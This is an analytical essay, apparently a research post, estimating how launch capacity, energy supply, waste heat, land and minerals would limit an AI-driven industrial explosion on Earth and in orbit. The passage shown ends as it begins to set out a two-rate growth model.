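Forethought sketches two scenarios to show how widely the timing could vary. In the slow one, SpaceX doesn't achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 Starships, each flying every six days. They make 18 × 365/6 = 1,095 launches that year and carry up about 4 GW of computing. Forecasts put new data centres on the ground at perhaps 100 GW by 2030, so orbit adds about 4%. If demand doubled every year, that 4% would delay the growth in demand on the ground by about three weeks.

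In the fast scenario, Starship begins launching Starlink satellites in 2026, as it actually did, and achieves rapid reuse in 2027. SpaceX has at least 48 Starships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 launches that year. By the end of 2030, up to 100 GW of computing is running in orbit. This would bring real relief. If there were also 100 GW on the ground, orbit would carry half the load, and demand on the ground would be one doubling behind where it would otherwise be.

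Going from four launches in 2026 to 10,000 in 2028 means doubling the launch rate about every two months. In the slow scenario, the launch rate doubles about every seven months, which is still very fast for a rocket new to orbit.

The scenarios also conflict with the cost estimates. If 48 ships make 10,000 launches in a year, each flies about 208 times. Even if the fleet doubled during the year, the average would be more than 100. Yet the launch cost of about $100 per kilogram assumes that each ship lasts ten flights, and SpaceX has reused its most-flown Falcon booster only 33 times. At ten flights per ship, 10,000 launches would use up 1,000 ships. The slow scenario has a smaller version of the same problem, with 61 flights per ship in 2031. Either Starships have to last much longer than the cost model assumes or factories have to build many more of them.

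Regulation is another obstacle. US aviation authorities currently allow Starship 145 launches a year across its sites, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought thinks they will probably raise the limit because the present administration favours the space industry, but the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centres to matter.

Critics find the fast scenario especially implausible because it leaves no time for accidents, bad weather or delays in building launch pads. Griessel reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also questioned whether Starmind could provide meaningful capacity, though his company competes with SpaceX's AI business. Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks most new capacity could be added there during the 2030s. Progress since May makes the slow scenario's date for reuse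 look pessimistic, but it is weak evidence that 10,000 launches will happen in 2028.

### How many launches a terawatt takes

In the slow scenario, each launch carries 4 GW / 1,095 = 3.65 MW of computing. A terawatt, about 5% of the power humanity now uses, would take about 274,000 launches. It would also take more than eight million satellites of 120 kilowatts each, over eight times as many as the FCC has approved.

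Since a launch carries 150 tonnes, these satellites weigh about 41 kilograms per kilowatt. By Forethought's figures, the solar array accounts for 17.6 kilograms and the radiator for 5.7, which leaves about 18 for the computers, structure and everything else. Forethought also considers a lighter array of 8.4 kilograms and a radiator of 2.8, and in its most optimistic case the servers lose 54% of their weight. The table shows how these reductions would change the number of launches, with the 54% cut applied to everything except the array and radiator.

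| Satellite design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Megawatts per launch | Launches for 1 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiators like the Space Station's | 112 | 1.3 | 750,000 |
| Slow scenario | 41 | 3.65 | 274,000 |
| Light array and radiator | 29 | 5.2 | 193,000 |
| Computers and structure also 54% lighter | 19 | 7.7 | 129,000 |
| The same, with 200 tonnes per launch | 19 | 10.3 | 97,000 |
| Light array and radiator, weightless computers | 11 | 13.4 | 75,000 |

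Lighter satellites could plausibly cut the number of launches to between a third and a half, but not to a few thousand. Even if the computers weighed nothing, the panels and radiators would fill 75,000 rockets.

The satellites also wear out. If they last five years, a fifth of the fleet needs replacing every year, so keeping 1 TW in orbit takes about 55,000 launches a year, each carrying 3.65 MW of satellites. That is about one launch every ten minutes. The fast scenario's 10,000 launches a year could never sustain more than about 180 GW, because at that point every launch would be replacing worn-out satellites. Longer-lived satellites would help a great deal, but owners may not want to keep ten-year-old chips running when new ones do much more work with the same power.

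### What launching relieves and what stays on Earth

An orbital data centre needs no power station, grid connection or cooling water. It also saves land. Forethought estimates that supplying 100 GW from solar panels on the ground would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres.

The rockets use much less energy than they save. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane per launch, roughly a fifth of it methane. Burning that methane releases about as much energy as 3.65 megawatts of satellites use in five months. Keeping 1,000 GW of computing running would take 55,000 launches a year, which would burn methane at an average rate of about 80 GW. Gas power stations on the ground would burn nearly 2,000 GW of fuel to power the same amount of computing.

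Manufacturing, the mines that supply it and the launch sites all stay on Earth. A terawatt of satellites at 41 kilograms per kilowatt weighs 41 million tonnes, and replacing a fifth of it each year takes about 8 million tonnes of new hardware. Most of the old hardware would burn up in the atmosphere, so nobody could recycle it. Forethought estimates that even 100 GW in orbit could leave 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere as the large satellite networks planned today, possibly damaging the ozone layer. The FCC has put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

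Chip production is the most important step that stays on Earth. Forethought expects it to limit orbital computing before launch capacity does. In that case, every chip in orbit would otherwise have drawn power on the ground, so demand on Earth would fall by the full power of the orbital fleet. If chip makers can expand freely, owners would put some AIs in orbit in addition to those on the ground, and demand on Earth would fall by less.

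The larger limitation is that this approach moves only the computers, which are a tiny part of Binder's automated economy. A satellite that generates electricity for its own chips can't power a steelworks in Texas. Launching data centres could therefore solve AI companies' current problem of finding power for their computers and still leave most of the footprint of an industrial explosion on Earth.

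### If AI speeds up the rockets too

Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as industrialisation did. The timing objection is about a world with such AI, so the forecast's dates don't apply directly.

Automated factories could remove some of the obstacles. If each Starship lasted 25 flights, 55,000 annual launches would use up about 2,200 ships a year. Boeing builds its 737 airliner at a rate of roughly 480 a year, so Starship production would be a large but conceivable industry. An economy that doubled every year could build it within a few years of the decision to do so. AIs could also design lighter satellites and plan safe routes through crowded orbits. They would have more trouble speeding up heat-shield tests, since engineers learn how a ship wears by flying it repeatedly.

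The same AI would raise demand. If automated industry on Earth makes both the satellites and everything else, orbital computing can grow faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of the economy's output. That could continue until most AIs ran in orbit, but the mines and factories that supplied them would still be growing on Earth.

Launch capacity built for data centres could also help industry in space start from a larger seed. The slow scenario's 1,095 launches a year could lift about 164,000 tonnes. A seed of 100,000 tonnes, ten doublings ahead of NASA's, would take 667 launches to reach low Earth orbit. Landing it on the Moon would take several times as many, because each ship needs tankers to refuel it on the way.

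## How much more energy could Earth supply before heat becomes the limit?

All the power that people use on Earth ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. The amount is now too small to matter much, but if people used 50 times as much power and got it from nuclear fuel, the heat would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide they have already added to the air. A 50-fold increase is fewer than six doublings. Data centres use far less power than that, and their supply is now limited mainly by grid connections and turbines.

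### What data centres use today

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 GW. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, so the data centres' share was 1.7%. Their share of all the energy humanity used was about 0.3%.

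In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November it raised this to about 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook* (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Euronews gives the same figure and attributes it to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (*Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Using 1,000 TWh in a year requires an average of 114 GW.

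These projections are far below the trend in AI chips. If AI's power use doubled every year from 30 GW in mid-2026, it would reach 480 GW by mid-2030, more than four times what the IEA expects for data centres of every kind. The IEA's data give some support to both the trend and the projections. The dedicated AI sites it tracks by satellite more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, slightly faster than doubling every year, but electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by only 50% in 2025. The agency thinks shortages of equipment and advanced chips make a much faster rise before 2030 less likely.

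Electricity is hard to get quickly because data centres take less time to build than the power lines and power stations that supply them. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese account of the November outlook, fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about the United Kingdom's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than current peak demand.

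Some American developers are therefore building their own gas power stations, but gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's customers face waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), and the company thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The IEA estimates that, to supply a data centre reliably, an on-site power station needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws.

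The two backlogs total 186 GW, about 1% of the power humanity uses. These delays matter a great deal to a company that wants to open a data centre in 2028, but they are weak evidence about how much power Earth could supply once automated factories were making the turbines.

### How far fossil fuels could go

Much of the new electricity will come from fossil fuels. Kitson reports that the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

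Oil would run short first. Binder expects a fast-growing economy to exhaust cheap oil after growing severalfold. He estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and could recover about 1,500 billion more, and that making today's buildings and equipment took about 500 billion. Making three more sets would therefore use up the remaining oil, so it would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold, or doubled twice.

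Oil would probably run out a little sooner, because people also burn it for transport and heating while they build. Binder puts the total for the first doubling of the economy at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. If each further addition of the same size took as much, oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

Gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of the recoverable supply. By Binder's estimates, an economy ten times the present size would need most of the rest.

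Coal is far more plentiful, at more than 10,000 billion tonnes. If a tonne releases 20 to 25 billion joules, 10,000 billion tonnes could supply humanity's current energy use for about 400 years. But if energy use doubled every year, the same coal would last only about eight years.

The climate would become intolerable before the coal ran out. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, which would raise carbon dioxide from 425 parts per million to around 2,000 and could warm the planet by 4 to 10°C. To double more than two or three times, an economy would need other energy sources for most of its growth, unless it could capture the carbon dioxide.

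### Fission, fusion and solar

Uranium could supply many more doublings, though not with today's reactors. Splitting a kilogram of uranium completely releases about 80 trillion joules, so supplying a petawatt would take about 390,000 tonnes a year. Today's reactors split less than 1% of mined uranium, so they would need about 40 million tonnes a year, more than 600 times what mines now produce. Breeder reactors would avoid most of this waste by turning the rest of the uranium into fuel. With them, the roughly 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium dissolved in seawater could supply a petawatt for more than 10,000 years, if someone found a cheap way to extract it.

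Fusion has even more fuel. The oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply a petawatt for hundreds of millions of years. But nobody runs a commercial fusion plant yet. The easiest reaction also needs tritium, which is so rare that reactors would have to make their own from lithium.

Solar power needs no fuel, and Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight. The limit is how much of the surface people are willing to cover with panels. Factories can also make panels in large numbers, and they are quick to install, while a large reactor usually takes years to build. In an economy that doubles every year or two, demand could outgrow the reactor before it opens.

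Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would also slow growth. Binder estimates that each doubling would take closer to two years than one.

### How much a petawatt would warm the Earth

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat within moments. A steelworks or a car turns most of its energy into heat just as quickly, and friction and cooling release nearly all the rest later. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

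The added heat per square metre is the power divided by Earth's surface area. For a petawatt from nuclear fuel, this is

10¹⁵ watts / (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres) = about 2 watts per square metre

Averaged over Earth's surface, the 18 TW that humanity uses now is 0.035 watts per square metre. The heat added is slightly less, because some of that energy comes from wind, water and sunlight that would have become heat anyway.

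Carbon dioxide warms the planet by making it harder for heat to escape. Climate scientists measure this effect, called forcing, in the same units. A standard approximation is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air now and C₀ is the amount before industry. With 425 parts per million now and 280 then, the forcing is about 2.2 watts per square metre. A petawatt of heat would therefore have nearly the same effect as all the carbon dioxide that people have added. Today's waste heat has about a sixtieth of the effect. Naudé says around a thirtieth, which is too high by this formula.

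Converting watts into degrees requires an assumption about how strongly the climate responds. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, and the UN climate panel's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, a petawatt would add about 1.6°C to the warming from greenhouse gases. The panel's likely range for a doubling is 2.5 to 4°C, which would put the warming from a petawatt between 1.3 and 2.1°C.

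Burning a tonne of coal releases its heat once, but the carbon dioxide it produces traps heat for centuries. Waste heat stops when people switch off the machines, so an economy that ran on nuclear power could reverse its heating by using less power, although the oceans would take a long time to cool.

### Why solar panels add less heat

A nuclear plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A solar panel on the ground mostly collects sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. The panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else, so the total heat added to the planet stays about the same.

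The total changes if the panel is darker or lighter than what it covers. For each watt of electricity, the extra heat is

(share of sunlight the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / panel efficiency

Suppose a solar panel reflects 10% of sunlight and turns 20% into electricity. On bright desert sand that reflects 35%, it adds (0.35 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On grassland that reflects 20%, it adds 0.5 watts. A panel floating on dark ocean that reflects 6% cools the planet slightly. The true effects are somewhat smaller, because air and clouds absorb part of the light that the ground reflects.

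Deserts are therefore a worse place for panels than they seem, at least in terms of heat. More efficient panels would help, since a panel that turns 30% of the light into electricity adds only about 0.8 watts of heat on the same sand.

A nuclear plant adds more heat than any of these. It typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest on site, so it adds about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity it delivers. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive a turbine would have much the same problem.

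| Source of one watt of electricity | Heat added to Earth |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat | 3 watts |
| Power beamed from space, with a fifth lost on arrival | 1.25 watts |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.25 watts |
| Solar panels on grassland | 0.5 watts |
| Solar panels on dark ocean | −0.2 watts |

The table includes beamed power because satellites could collect sunlight and send it to the ground as microwaves. This would save land, but most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth, so the energy that arrives is extra heat. Supplying a petawatt of electricity this way would warm the planet by about 2°C on the assumptions above.

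This limits how much industry in space could help industry on Earth. Satellites could supply a few more doublings of power, but beyond that, the factories and computers would have to move off Earth too. Orbital data centres would move the computers.

### When growth would reach the limit

The best-known date for the heat limit comes from the physicist Thomas Murphy. *The outer limits* (2022), a University of California San Diego account of his work, starts from energy use of 18 TW and assumes it grows tenfold each century, as it has in the past. At that rate, energy use would reach 1,000 TW by about 2200, and Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Murphy says he uses the calculation to show that past growth can't continue, not as a prediction.

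Naudé repeats the calculation for a world with superintelligent AI. He assumes that the economy grows 35% a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, or 31.5% a year. He calculates that the oceans would boil once the economy released about 220,000 TW of heat, some 12,000 times what it releases now. In his abstract, he says this would happen about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence, but that figure uses the growth rate of the economy instead of the growth rate of energy use. The correct rate gives about 30 years, which he also reports.

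Boiling is a poor limit because, as Naudé acknowledges, people would be in serious trouble long before that. The table applies his growth rate and two others to smaller amounts of heat. It assumes that all the energy comes from fuel and that each watt per square metre eventually adds 0.8°C.

| Heat released | Eventual warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at Naudé's rate | Years at one doubling a year |
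|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 0.2°C | 75 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 640 TW | 1°C | 157 | 11 | 5 |
| 1,000 TW | 1.6°C | 177 | 13 | 6 |
| 2,000 TW | 3°C | 207 | 15 | 7 |
| 220,000 TW | Oceans boil, by Naudé's formula | 414 | 30 | 14 |

At Naudé's growth rate, waste heat would match the warming effect of today's carbon dioxide in 13 years, less than half the time he gives for boiling.

Several of his assumptions are weak. The 0.9 is a correlation, which measures how closely economic growth and energy growth move together. It can be 0.9 even if energy grows half as fast as the economy. The IEA expects the link to be weak because it thinks AI will mainly raise output in services that use little energy. It estimates that an AI-driven boost to growth would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035.

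The IEA's estimate is based on AI making people more productive at particular tasks, so it is a poor guide to an industrial explosion, in which most growth would be in heavy industry. Energy use would then have to grow almost as fast as the economy unless production became more efficient. Naudé's growth rate means a doubling every 2.2 years, close to Binder's estimate for an economy without fossil fuels. Naudé's rate is therefore plausible if full automation happens, even though his argument for it is poor.

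Reaching that rate would probably take a few years. If all energy use at first grew as slowly as electricity does in Binder's model of the transition, and doubled every year after the first two doublings, it would reach a petawatt about ten years after full automation.

Naudé also argues that more efficient computers can't prevent the problem, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which is too low to matter here. The AI server in Binder's model uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, that would be about 140,000 times the minimum, so efficiency could double 17 times before reaching it. In Naudé's example, the number of operations doubles every two years, so efficiency gains could offset that growth for 34 years. The rest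 of the economy is a bigger concern, since making steel and moving earth can't become 100,000 times more efficient.

His date for boiling is also too early because heating the oceans would take more energy than his economy would have used in total by then. Warming all their water by 85°C would take about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly 20 times as much. At his growth rate, the economy would need about ten more years to release that much heat.

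The oceans would also slow smaller amounts of warming, which could be dangerous. Much of the 1.6°C from a petawatt would take decades to arrive. An economy that doubled every year or two could multiply its heat output many times before people felt the full effect of the first petawatt, so they would have to act on calculations rather than wait for the temperature to rise.

The biggest problem with all these dates is the assumption that every watt adds new heat. That is true of nuclear power and power from space, but an economy that ran on solar panels would reach the limit later, or never if it put the panels on dark enough surfaces.

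### Making room by reflecting sunlight

People could also offset waste heat by reflecting or blocking more sunlight, using reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, white paint on surfaces or shades in space. A petawatt is about 0.8% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so reducing absorption by that much would cancel the average warming from a petawatt of waste heat.

Reflecting sunlight away from Earth would make the limit less strict. But it would not cool the same places and seasons that waste heat warms, so it could change rainfall even if the average temperature stayed the same. Someone would also have to keep reflecting sunlight for as long as the economy ran, because the warming would return if they stopped.

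Offsetting ten petawatts of heat would mean giving up about 8% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, leaving less for crops and forests. This would also delay the limit only briefly if energy use grows fast. Going from one petawatt to ten takes only 3.3 doublings, which is three to seven years if energy use doubles every one to two years.

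## How much land and mineral supply would the growth take?

Solar panels add much less heat than nuclear plants, but they take up far more land. Binder's design, the thin plastic film that robots staple to the ground, delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre on average. The panel turns a quarter of that into electricity, and dust, high temperatures and wiring cost another fifth:

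200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At that rate, 100 TW (about five times what humanity uses now) takes 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than Algeria. A petawatt takes 25 million, about the area of North America. Six petawatts take 150 million, which is all the land on Earth, including Antarctica.

An economy that also runs at night needs more than this. The batteries in the design return only about 55% of the energy put into them, and power lines lose some too. Binder's energy figures imply that a system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line needs about 1.5 times as many panels for each watt it delivers. With a 3,000-kilometre line, roughly the distance from the central Sahara to Germany, it needs about twice as many.

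| Power delivered | Panels alone (million km²) | With batteries and a 1,000 km line (million km²) | Share of all land, with batteries and line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.5% |
| 1 PW | 25 | 38 | 25% |
| 4 PW | 100 | 150 | 100% |
| 6 PW | 150 | 230 | more than all of it |

The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres. 100 TW would take up less than half of it, but about 240 TW, little more than one doubling later, would fill it. A petawatt would take four times the area of the Sahara, which is more than twice the world's cropland of about 16 million square kilometres.

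Today's solar farms need even more land. Forethought estimates that 100 GW would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, or only 10 to 20 watts per square metre. The first doublings would probably use panels closer to today's.

Putting panels at sea would reduce the land needed. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so a petawatt would take about a tenth of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a much smaller area, with less than 2% of the oceans being enough for a hundredfold increase in energy use, or about 2 PW. The sunlight reaching 2% of the oceans does come to nearly 2 PW, but Binder's panels would turn only a fifth of it into power. Floating panels would also have to survive salt and storms, which a film designed for dry ground could not, and they would shade the plankton that marine animals depend on.

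Nuclear power needs perhaps three square kilometres per gigawatt, compared with 38 for the solar installation with batteries and a long transmission line. A petawatt of nuclear power would fit in about 3 million square kilometres, but nuclear growth would reach the heat limit well before a petawatt.

### Metals for the power system

Binder also estimates how much of each element the solar power system would contain, including its batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes. The last column is world reserves divided by the amount needed per watt.

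| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Power at which need passes reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
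| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | over 6 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | over 6 PW |

Caesium and iodine would run short before 100 TW. Binder doesn't think either shortage would stop the expansion, because plenty of iodine could be extracted from seawater at a higher price, and it should be possible to design panels without caesium. He expects tin to become a constraint near 1 PW. Demand for nickel would also exceed reserves at about that point, though he doesn't single it out.

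Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the land, but this holds only if miners find much of the estimated 3.5 billion tonnes in undiscovered deposits. The copper needed would exceed today's reserves at 1.1 PW, when the panels, with batteries and lines, would cover a little over a quarter of the land. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) estimates that geologists have already located 1.5 billion tonnes, enough for about 1.7 PW.

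The table also counts only one set of equipment, which lasts a year. Replacing it hardly matters while the economy doubles every few months, but once growth slows, the whole system needs replacing every year. Unless the metals are recycled, they have to be mined again each time. At 100 TW, the panels alone would need about 260 million tonnes of new plastic a year, more than half of what the world makes now. Longer-lived panels would avoid this but take more energy to build.

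### Reserves, resources and poorer ores

The world could use up today's reserves of a mineral and still have more to mine. The appendices to the US Geological Survey's annual minerals summary (USGS (2026)) define a resource as a concentration of material that people can extract now or might be able to extract later. Reserves are the part that they could extract profitably today, and the survey compares them to a company's working inventory. In 1970 the world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves have grown to 980 million.

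This is good evidence that a reserve figure isn't a limit, but weaker evidence that reserves can grow fast enough to supply an industrial explosion. Reserves grew 3.5-fold in 54 years, doubling about every 30 years. If copper mining doubled every year from today's 23 million tonnes, it would use up present reserves in about five years and every known deposit about six months later.

The power system is also a small part of copper demand. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes of copper mined so far is still in use in buildings and equipment. Beyond today's stock, an economy five times the size, built the same way, would need another 3.2 billion tonnes, while a 100 TW solar system needs only 88 million. An economy ten times today's size would need another 7.2 billion tonnes beyond today's stock, which exceeds Flanagan's total for located and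 undiscovered copper combined. Recycling could add very little, because in an economy that doubles every year, ten-year-old equipment amounts to about a thousandth of the current stock.

Builders would therefore have to use less copper. Aluminium is the obvious substitute, and it makes up about 8% of Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper. Flanagan also lists optical fibre as a substitute in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so replacing copper with it would make the energy problem slightly worse.

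Miners can also dig poorer ore. The metal content, or grade, of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Halving the grade doubles the ore needed and roughly doubles the equipment needed to mine and crush it. Binder estimates that grades would fall to about 0.37% in an economy twice the present size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times. Mines would then need 1.4, 2 and 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do now.

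This gradual rise may end in a sudden jump. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur either in distinct ore minerals or as single atoms scattered through ordinary rock, with little in between. For copper, the boundary is probably near 0.1%. Below that concentration, a mill can't separate out grains of ore and has to break down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such boundary.

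Nickel could also come from the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of metal-rich rock contain about 270 million tonnes of it, nearly twice the reserves on land. As of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, mainly because the international body in charge hadn't finished writing the rules.

### How much costlier mining slows growth

Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and mines for iron and other ores about 1.5 times. Together, these increases would lower his central growth rate from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, so the economy would take about eight days longer to double. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times the equipment, the rate would be 0.75. The effect is small because mining makes up about 4% of what goes into new buildings and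 equipment.

I would trust this estimate for the first two or three doublings.

By then the economy is four to eight times its present size, and copper grades are approaching Skinner's boundary. A petawatt is between five and six doublings away, so reaching it would depend on substitutes that Binder's model doesn't include.

The gold people already hold as jewellery, coins and bars would last electronics makers almost nine years, even if they doubled their use every year. These holdings exceed 200,000 tonnes, and electronics use less than a tenth of the gold mined each year. Replacing today's mines with common rock would be very expensive. A commenter on Binder's essay calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver this way would cost more than the entire economy, and the arithmetic for gold is correct. Average rock contains about four parts of gold per billion, so producing 3,300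 tonnes a year would mean processing more than 800 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 a tonne, that would cost about as much as the world economy produces.

Silver could be a problem sooner because today's solar panels, unlike Binder's, contain it. Threshold Letter's *What the Machine Eats*, a newsletter citing industry figures, reports that solar manufacturers tripled their use of silver in a decade. Demand for silver has exceeded supply for five years, and the price has more than doubled since the start of 2025.

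The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world doesn't have enough resources of the kinds now in use to produce 30 times as much. RethinkX's *The Mythology of Mineral Shortages* argues, in effect, that Earth's stocks are abundant and that shortages arise when people can't apply enough energy and labour to extract them. The two views are compatible because they fit different minerals. Copper supports the first, since even an economy ten times today's size would have to replace much of its copper with other materials. Aluminium and iron support the second, and robots would supply the labour. Neither paper addresses how long it takes to open a mine.

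### How long a mine takes to open

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 mining projects discovered since 1990. The 203 now operating took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. The other 29 have completed feasibility studies but haven't opened, and Manalo expects them to take nearly 30 years. In the United States, the average is 19.1 years, according to S&P Global (2025).

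Manalo calculates that the 30-year figure is five times the lead time of the 1990s, which would make the earlier lead time about six years. This comparison exaggerates the change, because his study could include a mine that opened in the 1990s only if it had taken less than ten years. Still, those mines show that some can open much faster than the present average.

AIs could speed up surveys and mine design, and robots could dig day and night. They would have less influence over permits, which Manalo identifies as the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026 onwards. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. In March 2026 a court let the mining company take ownership of the land, but the company still needs state permits, and production may not begin until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered.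 In Ecuador, the government licensed the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after farmers and Indigenous groups protested that the mine would threaten their water.

In an economy that doubles every year, a 14-year wait spans 14 doublings. Expanding existing mines and opening known deposits would cover the first few doublings. After that, growth would require either much faster approval or materials that don't come from new mines.

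Trade restrictions can cause shortages sooner. FP Analytics (2025) lists gallium, germanium, indium and tantalum among the materials that AI hardware needs, and none of these appear in Binder's table for the power system. The International Monetary Fund's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could account for more than a tenth of world demand for gallium, but only about 2% of demand for copper and for silicon. China refines 80% to 90% of the world's gallium, silicon and rare earths, and it restricted gallium exports in 2023.

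### Water, waste and habitat

Mining also damages its surroundings, which totals in tonnes don't measure. Mining 3.2 billion tonnes of copper from ore that averages 0.35% would leave about 900 billion tonnes of crushed rock. Heaped 20 metres deep, the rock would cover an area slightly larger than Wales. That area is tiny compared with the area of the solar panels, but the waste can leak acid and metals into rivers for decades, causing damage well beyond the heaps.

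The panels in Binder's design would harm habitat more than today's solar farms do. Sheep can graze under panels on raised frames, but a plastic film stapled to the soil leaves no room for plants. The design is so quick to build because it uses this film, so the fastest way to expand solar power is also one of the most damaging to habitat.

Data centres already show these conflicts on a small scale. Supplying the 55 GW they averaged in 2025 from today's solar farms would take roughly 2,800 to 5,500 square kilometres, one or two times the area of Luxembourg. The IMF finds that land rarely limits the largest data centres, whose developers look for cheap power, water and fast fibre-optic links. Cooling them can take millions of gallons of water a day. Two square kilometres of irrigated crops use about a million gallons a day, so the amount is negligible for a country but can matter a great deal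 to a dry town.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a 290-acre data-centre project after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The same month, a judge in Virginia struck down the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for data centres beside a Civil War battlefield. Together, the two sites cover less than ten square kilometres, and neither dispute was about a shortage of land in the United States.

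### Enough minerals, but not enough room

An industrial explosion could have all the iron and aluminium it needed and still displace people. In principle, builders could put the first 100 TW of solar panels in deserts and leave farms alone, but they might not, because long transmission lines lengthen the energy payback time. With batteries, Binder puts that time at 4.3 days for panels right beside a factory, 10.4 days with a 1,000-kilometre line and 28 days with a 3,000-kilometre line. Unless the factory can move to the desert too, an owner who wants to grow quickly would rather use nearby fields than a distant desert.

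Farmers would struggle to outbid that owner. A hectare of wheat brings in a little over $1,000 a year. A hectare of Binder's panels would produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year before storage losses, worth $35,000 even at one cent each. Wheat would pay better only if equipment and upkeep took almost all of that.

Farmers who own their land could profit by selling it, but tenants and herders who don't own the land they use would get little or nothing. Food would cost more as cropland shrank. Wild land is cheaper than farmland, so builders would have a strong reason to use it first wherever governments hadn't reserved it.

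## How long would the gap last, and how much demand would Earth bear?

People might accept solar panels on a quarter of the world's land for two years, but they would be less likely to accept them for twenty. The length of the gap depends mainly on how fast industry doubles on Earth and in space. Nobody knows either rate, but a simple model can show how much each one matters.

### A model with two growth rates

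This model is an illustration, not a forecast. It measures all industry by the power it uses, and assumes that industry in each place doubles at a steady rate:

Earth's power use = E₀ × 2^(t/TE)

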